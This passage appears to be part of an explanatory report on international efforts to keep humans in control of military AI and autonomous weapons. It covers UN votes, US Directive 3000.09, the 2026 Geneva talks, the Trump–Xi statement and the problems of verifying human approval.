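The resolution passed in December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The committee vote on 6 November was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents in December were nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that all nuclear weapons states either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

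Britain and France voted against a text that took note of their own pledge. A government may vote against the resolution because it objects to outsiders setting rules for its arsenal, so a no vote doesn't show that it wants machines to launch its weapons. In committee in November, the American delegation warned of "a global governance regime" for AI, but it was explaining its vote on a separate, broader resolution about military AI. 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported that in early December 2026, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their nuclear weapons under human control.

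### Limiting the risk of an accident

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want states to agree on a maximum acceptable risk of accidental launch and then show that their systems stay below it, whatever mix of people and machines they use. The idea comes from nuclear power regulation. In 1986 American regulators set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. For accidental launches, Saltini and Pan suggest a limit such as a one in 10 million chance per year.

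Engineers would start with a possible fault and estimate the chance that each later check fails to stop it. For example, an AI system might falsely report a missile attack once a year. Other systems might miss the error one time in 100, the officers on duty might miss it one time in ten, and leaders who receive the warning might launch one time in 100. Multiplying these gives a one in 100,000 chance of a mistaken launch each year, which is 100 times the limit. Even with a human still in the loop, the risk would rise to one in 20,000 if officers came to trust the software so much that they missed half of its errors.

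The figures in this example are invented, and real ones would be very hard to get. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method deals poorly with human and organisational failures, which played a large part in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Governments would also have to reveal a lot about their most secret systems before a rival would believe their estimates.

A state could still use the method privately to find its weakest check. In the example, halving either the officers' error rate or the rate at which the AI falsely reports an attack would halve the total risk. If neither change brought the risk below the limit, Saltini and Pan would have the state add safeguards or remove the AI from that part of the system.

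## Can rival states agree to keep people in control?

A government's promise to keep people in control reassures a rival only if the rival has reason to believe it. So far states have agreed on general wording about autonomous weapons but very little about the software that recommends targets. No treaty specifically requires human control of either, and outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a person approved an attack.

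### The American directive

The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), tells designers to build weapons that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. The Arms Control Association points out that neither the 2012 version nor the 2023 version defines "appropriate levels". American officials defend this flexibility by saying that the right level depends on the weapon, the target and the setting. A commander who decides where and when to launch a drone may therefore satisfy the directive without seeing what it attacks.

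An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and from a similar panel before the armed forces field it. Among other things, the reviewers check that the weapon will keep to the time and area the commander intended, and that it will otherwise break off the attack or ask an operator. Some weapons don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
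- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles
- weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment

The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

The second exemption covers automatic air defence, where operators have the least time to judge and where Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The directive does not cover cyber operations, although they are among the most likely settings for a flash war. Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible, said other policies govern these operations, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

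Under the first exemption, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that loses its link, for example because of jamming, must not attack a target that no operator has chosen. An American drone that flew without a link and chose its own target, as the Russian one did in Zaporizhzhia, would count as autonomous and need the full review.

In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the rules every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the update to respect the chain of command and to fit a policy that includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Trump wants AI to be "controllable", which he defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but the memorandum contains nothing about human judgment over the use of force. He also wants contracts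 to bar companies from disabling or altering military AI without the government's approval, which officials had feared Anthropic might do.

Critics disagreed about what to fix. In a letter published by his office, Senator Ruben Gallego warned against a fast revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgment. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions without starting again. A Washington Examiner commentary, *Trump’s AI mandate*, argued that definitions would achieve little and that engineers should build human control into the weapons. The deadline was in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

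NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Senate panel has approved a bill that would turn some of the directive's testing requirements into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. The bill doesn't specify what human judgment would involve either. But a law would give a rival somewhat better evidence of what the United States will do, because a secretary of war can rewrite a directive but not a statute.

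### A promise to train people

In February 2023 the United States also launched a non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it agree that people who use military AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand its limits, make informed judgments and reduce the risk of automation bias. Unlike the directive, the declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons.

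Training is reasonable to ask for, and may partly explain why wrong advice misled West Point cadets less often than civilians. But it does not help a well-trained officer who has 20 seconds to consider each name. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan. China and Russia had not, so it is mostly a set of promises among the United States and its partners.

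The United States launched the declaration at the first summit on military AI, but later summits haven't closed that gap. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, neither the United States nor China joined that summit's final declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

Even allies use different standards. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares Britain's "appropriate human oversight" with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". It also reports that 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025.

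### Why do most rules stop at the weapon?

The Geneva talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons, and their mandate covers lethal autonomous weapons. Software that ranks targets doesn't attack anything by itself, so it falls outside the mandate unless someone treats it as a component of a weapon. Directive 3000.09 has much the same limit.

Governments can also argue that decision support needs no special rule, because a person approves the strike and the law of war already applies to that person. This is a good argument when the person exercises real judgment. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, think the approval usually comes too late, since most of the process is over by the time an AI system presents a particular strike for approval or veto.

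States would also struggle to define which software a rule covered. A targeting program may share its maps, databases and language model with logistics and intelligence staff, and few states would let outsiders examine how they gather intelligence. A rule on any AI that influences an attack might also cover weather forecasting software.

The line between autonomous weapons and other weapons leaves armies an easy loophole. A weapon that selects a target and then waits for someone to press a button is not autonomous under most definitions, even if that person knows nothing about the target. The sentence on "nominal human input" that negotiators removed from the Geneva draft would have closed part of this loophole.

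### The talks in Geneva

The expert group met for 30 days in all between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. At a meeting the following week, the chair described "elements" for a future instrument, according to the United Nations transcript. They include a description of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and accountability measures. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise the control directly or indirectly, so a commander could exercise it by setting limits in advance.

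Much of what the group left out concerns software that changes. France's delegate listed as missing the legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a weapon's ability to alter its own mission parameters, and the technical details of testing. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

The review conference in November had to decide what to do with these elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year, and more than 100 states wanted a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Stanciuc reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers,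 including the European Union, and that delegates had to continue informally.

Before dawn on 21 November, the conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may or may not be binding. Several supporters of a treaty had softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The experts will report back in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that others would view it less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

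Russia's delegate had argued in September that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI, and that nobody had given convincing reasons for new bans or restrictions. Russia also sees advantages in autonomous weapons, including for complying with the law of war. Its armed forces were already using drones of this kind in Ukraine, so it had an interest in avoiding new limits.

In September, the US delegate said experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. In November, the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines rather than binding rules. The delegate was partly right that the work is unfinished, but the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command only a month earlier. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted binding rules too.

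China's position is harder to classify. Its delegate welcomed the September report, supported further development of rules and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. In 2022 China had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but one of the features it listed was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Very few armies would want to build a weapon like that, so the ban would do little to restrict them.

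Supporters of a treaty want one soon because rules are easier to agree on before a weapon becomes common. Austria's delegate warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law, and said that another round of discussion would not settle the open questions. Panama's delegate proposed limiting the talks to five days if they continued without a mandate to negotiate. In partial reply, India's delegate said that states "inhabit different security realities" and asked the group not to stigmatise new technology.

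States that want a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. India, South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of the earlier treaties. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. A new ban may also lose members if they feel threatened by a state that hasn't joined it.

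### What did Trump and Xi agree?

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, while the delegates in Geneva were still arguing. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement's scope in two different ways. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

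The second version requires much less. A president who ordered a war would satisfy it, even if machines then chose all the targets. It also would not cover a single drone strike on a petrol station.

Voice of America reported that neither version appears in a written statement released after the talks. In China's account, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", without the specific commitment on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement is therefore less firm than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, which both governments put in writing.

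Each government has publicly accused the other of neglecting human control. In March 2026 a Chinese defence spokesman, answering a question about the Pentagon's demands on technology companies, called for "human primacy" and warned of "technological runaway", according to China Daily's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). Trump's June memorandum accused unnamed competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". In a commentary published by CNAS (2022), an American think tank, an analyst who had spoken with retired Chinese military leaders found that neither side trusted the other on human control.

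Some of the more detailed work happens outside government. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by Sisson and other members of an American and a Chinese delegation, draws on a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. In Brookings' more recent *Advancing human control of military AI*, an American and a Chinese author each discuss steps their governments could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Such authors can explore ideas that officials can't yet endorse, but they have no power to commit either country's military to anything.

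Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. Xiao gives reasons to doubt this in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, describing how Washington has tied "winning the AI race" to export controls and investment screening in the name of national security. CNAS (2026) suggests moving the discussion of nuclear AI to working-level experts, who could decide what human control requires in practice. It also suggests extending the discussion to conventional weapons.

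### Why are missiles easier to check than software?

Nuclear arms control relied heavily on counting weapons. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Silos, submarines and bombers are large enough for satellites to photograph. Building another 100 missiles would take a state a long time, and its rival would have a good chance of noticing before they changed the balance.

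Human control is a way of using a weapon, so inspectors would have no object to count. If a treaty required an operator to approve every drone attack, compliance might depend on a single setting in the drones' software. An army could change that setting across its whole fleet overnight, without building or moving anything.

The army could hide violations by restoring the setting before inspectors arrived and changing it again once they had gone. This is a bigger difficulty than the number of drones. If 1 per cent of 100,000 drones broke the rule and the army hadn't hidden the violations, inspectors who checked 300 at random would find at least one about 95 per cent of the time.

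Inspectors who read a drone's code would still need to know that the drone will run the same code in a war. Few armies would show them the code anyway, because an enemy who learned how a drone recognises a tank could design a decoy to fool the drone. The code also can't show whether the person pressing the button has looked at the evidence, and commanders often don't know that about their own staff.

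States sometimes agree to rules that nobody can check. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme after joining it. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, adopted under the same convention as the Geneva talks, has no inspectors either, yet states appear to have kept to it. One likely reason is that blinding soldiers offers little military advantage. An unverified ban on drones that can still find their targets when jammed would probably be much harder to keep, because those drones offer a large advantage.

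### What could one state show another?

An army could log who approved each attack, when, and what was on their screen. To make the log hard to rewrite, software can turn each day's entries into a short code, which the army sends to its rival without revealing the entries. If one of the army's drones later hits the rival's ship, the army can show the rival that day's log to check against the code. A match would show that nobody changed the log after the army sent the code. It wouldn't show that every weapon kept a log, or that the entries were true, since a program can enter an officer's name.

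A state can sometimes get evidence without its rival's cooperation, as Ukrainian experts did from the unencrypted computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone. But an army that knows the enemy may recover its drones can encrypt later ones.

Demonstrations are easier to arrange. Foreign officers could watch a drone lose its link and fly home instead of choosing a target. This would show that the drone can do so, but not that its owner would leave the feature on in a war. The American delegation in Geneva proposed that states voluntarily explain how they apply the law to autonomous weapons, partly to build confidence, and India made a similar suggestion. Such exchanges would be more informative than a flight demonstration if they covered how many people review targets and how long the reviews take, because a large trained staff is expensive to fake.

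Limits on range or location most resemble nuclear arms control, because they work whatever the software does. A drone that flies at 25 metres a second for 20 minutes covers 30 kilometres. If two states kept such drones at least 50 kilometres from their border, the drones couldn't start a flash war across it, even with no person approving attacks. Satellites could help check where large uncrewed ships and aircraft are, but they couldn't count millions of drones each small enough to fit in a car boot.

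A hotline lets a government say quickly that an attack was a mistake, though it can't prove who approved the attack. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. CNAS argues that exchanging views can help the two powers tell accidents from intended uses. A phone call is too slow to stop an exchange of fire that lasts seconds, but it might prevent the next one. An apology would be more believable with a log to support it. A hotline also works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

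A state can also restrain itself without waiting for an agreement. Its rival will learn more from restraint that requires sacrifice or is slow to reverse, such as building a weapon with no autonomous mode, than from a policy that officials review every year. But a state that gives up the autonomous mode can't quickly get it back if its rival has been lying.

Imperfect evidence can be enough to justify keeping human approval. In an example with invented figures, state A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that state B has handed decisions to machines, and B then opens its logs. If a state that had kept human approval would produce convincing logs 80 per cent of the time, and one that hadn't could fake them 30 per cent of the time, convincing logs should lower A's estimate to 20 per cent. In the version of the two-state game where both outcomes were stable, A did better to keep human approval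 as long as that chance was below 25 per cent, so the logs would be enough. A state that feared a heavier defeat needed the chance to be below 12.5 per cent, so it would want more evidence. A second, independent piece of the same strength would lower the estimate to about 9 per cent.
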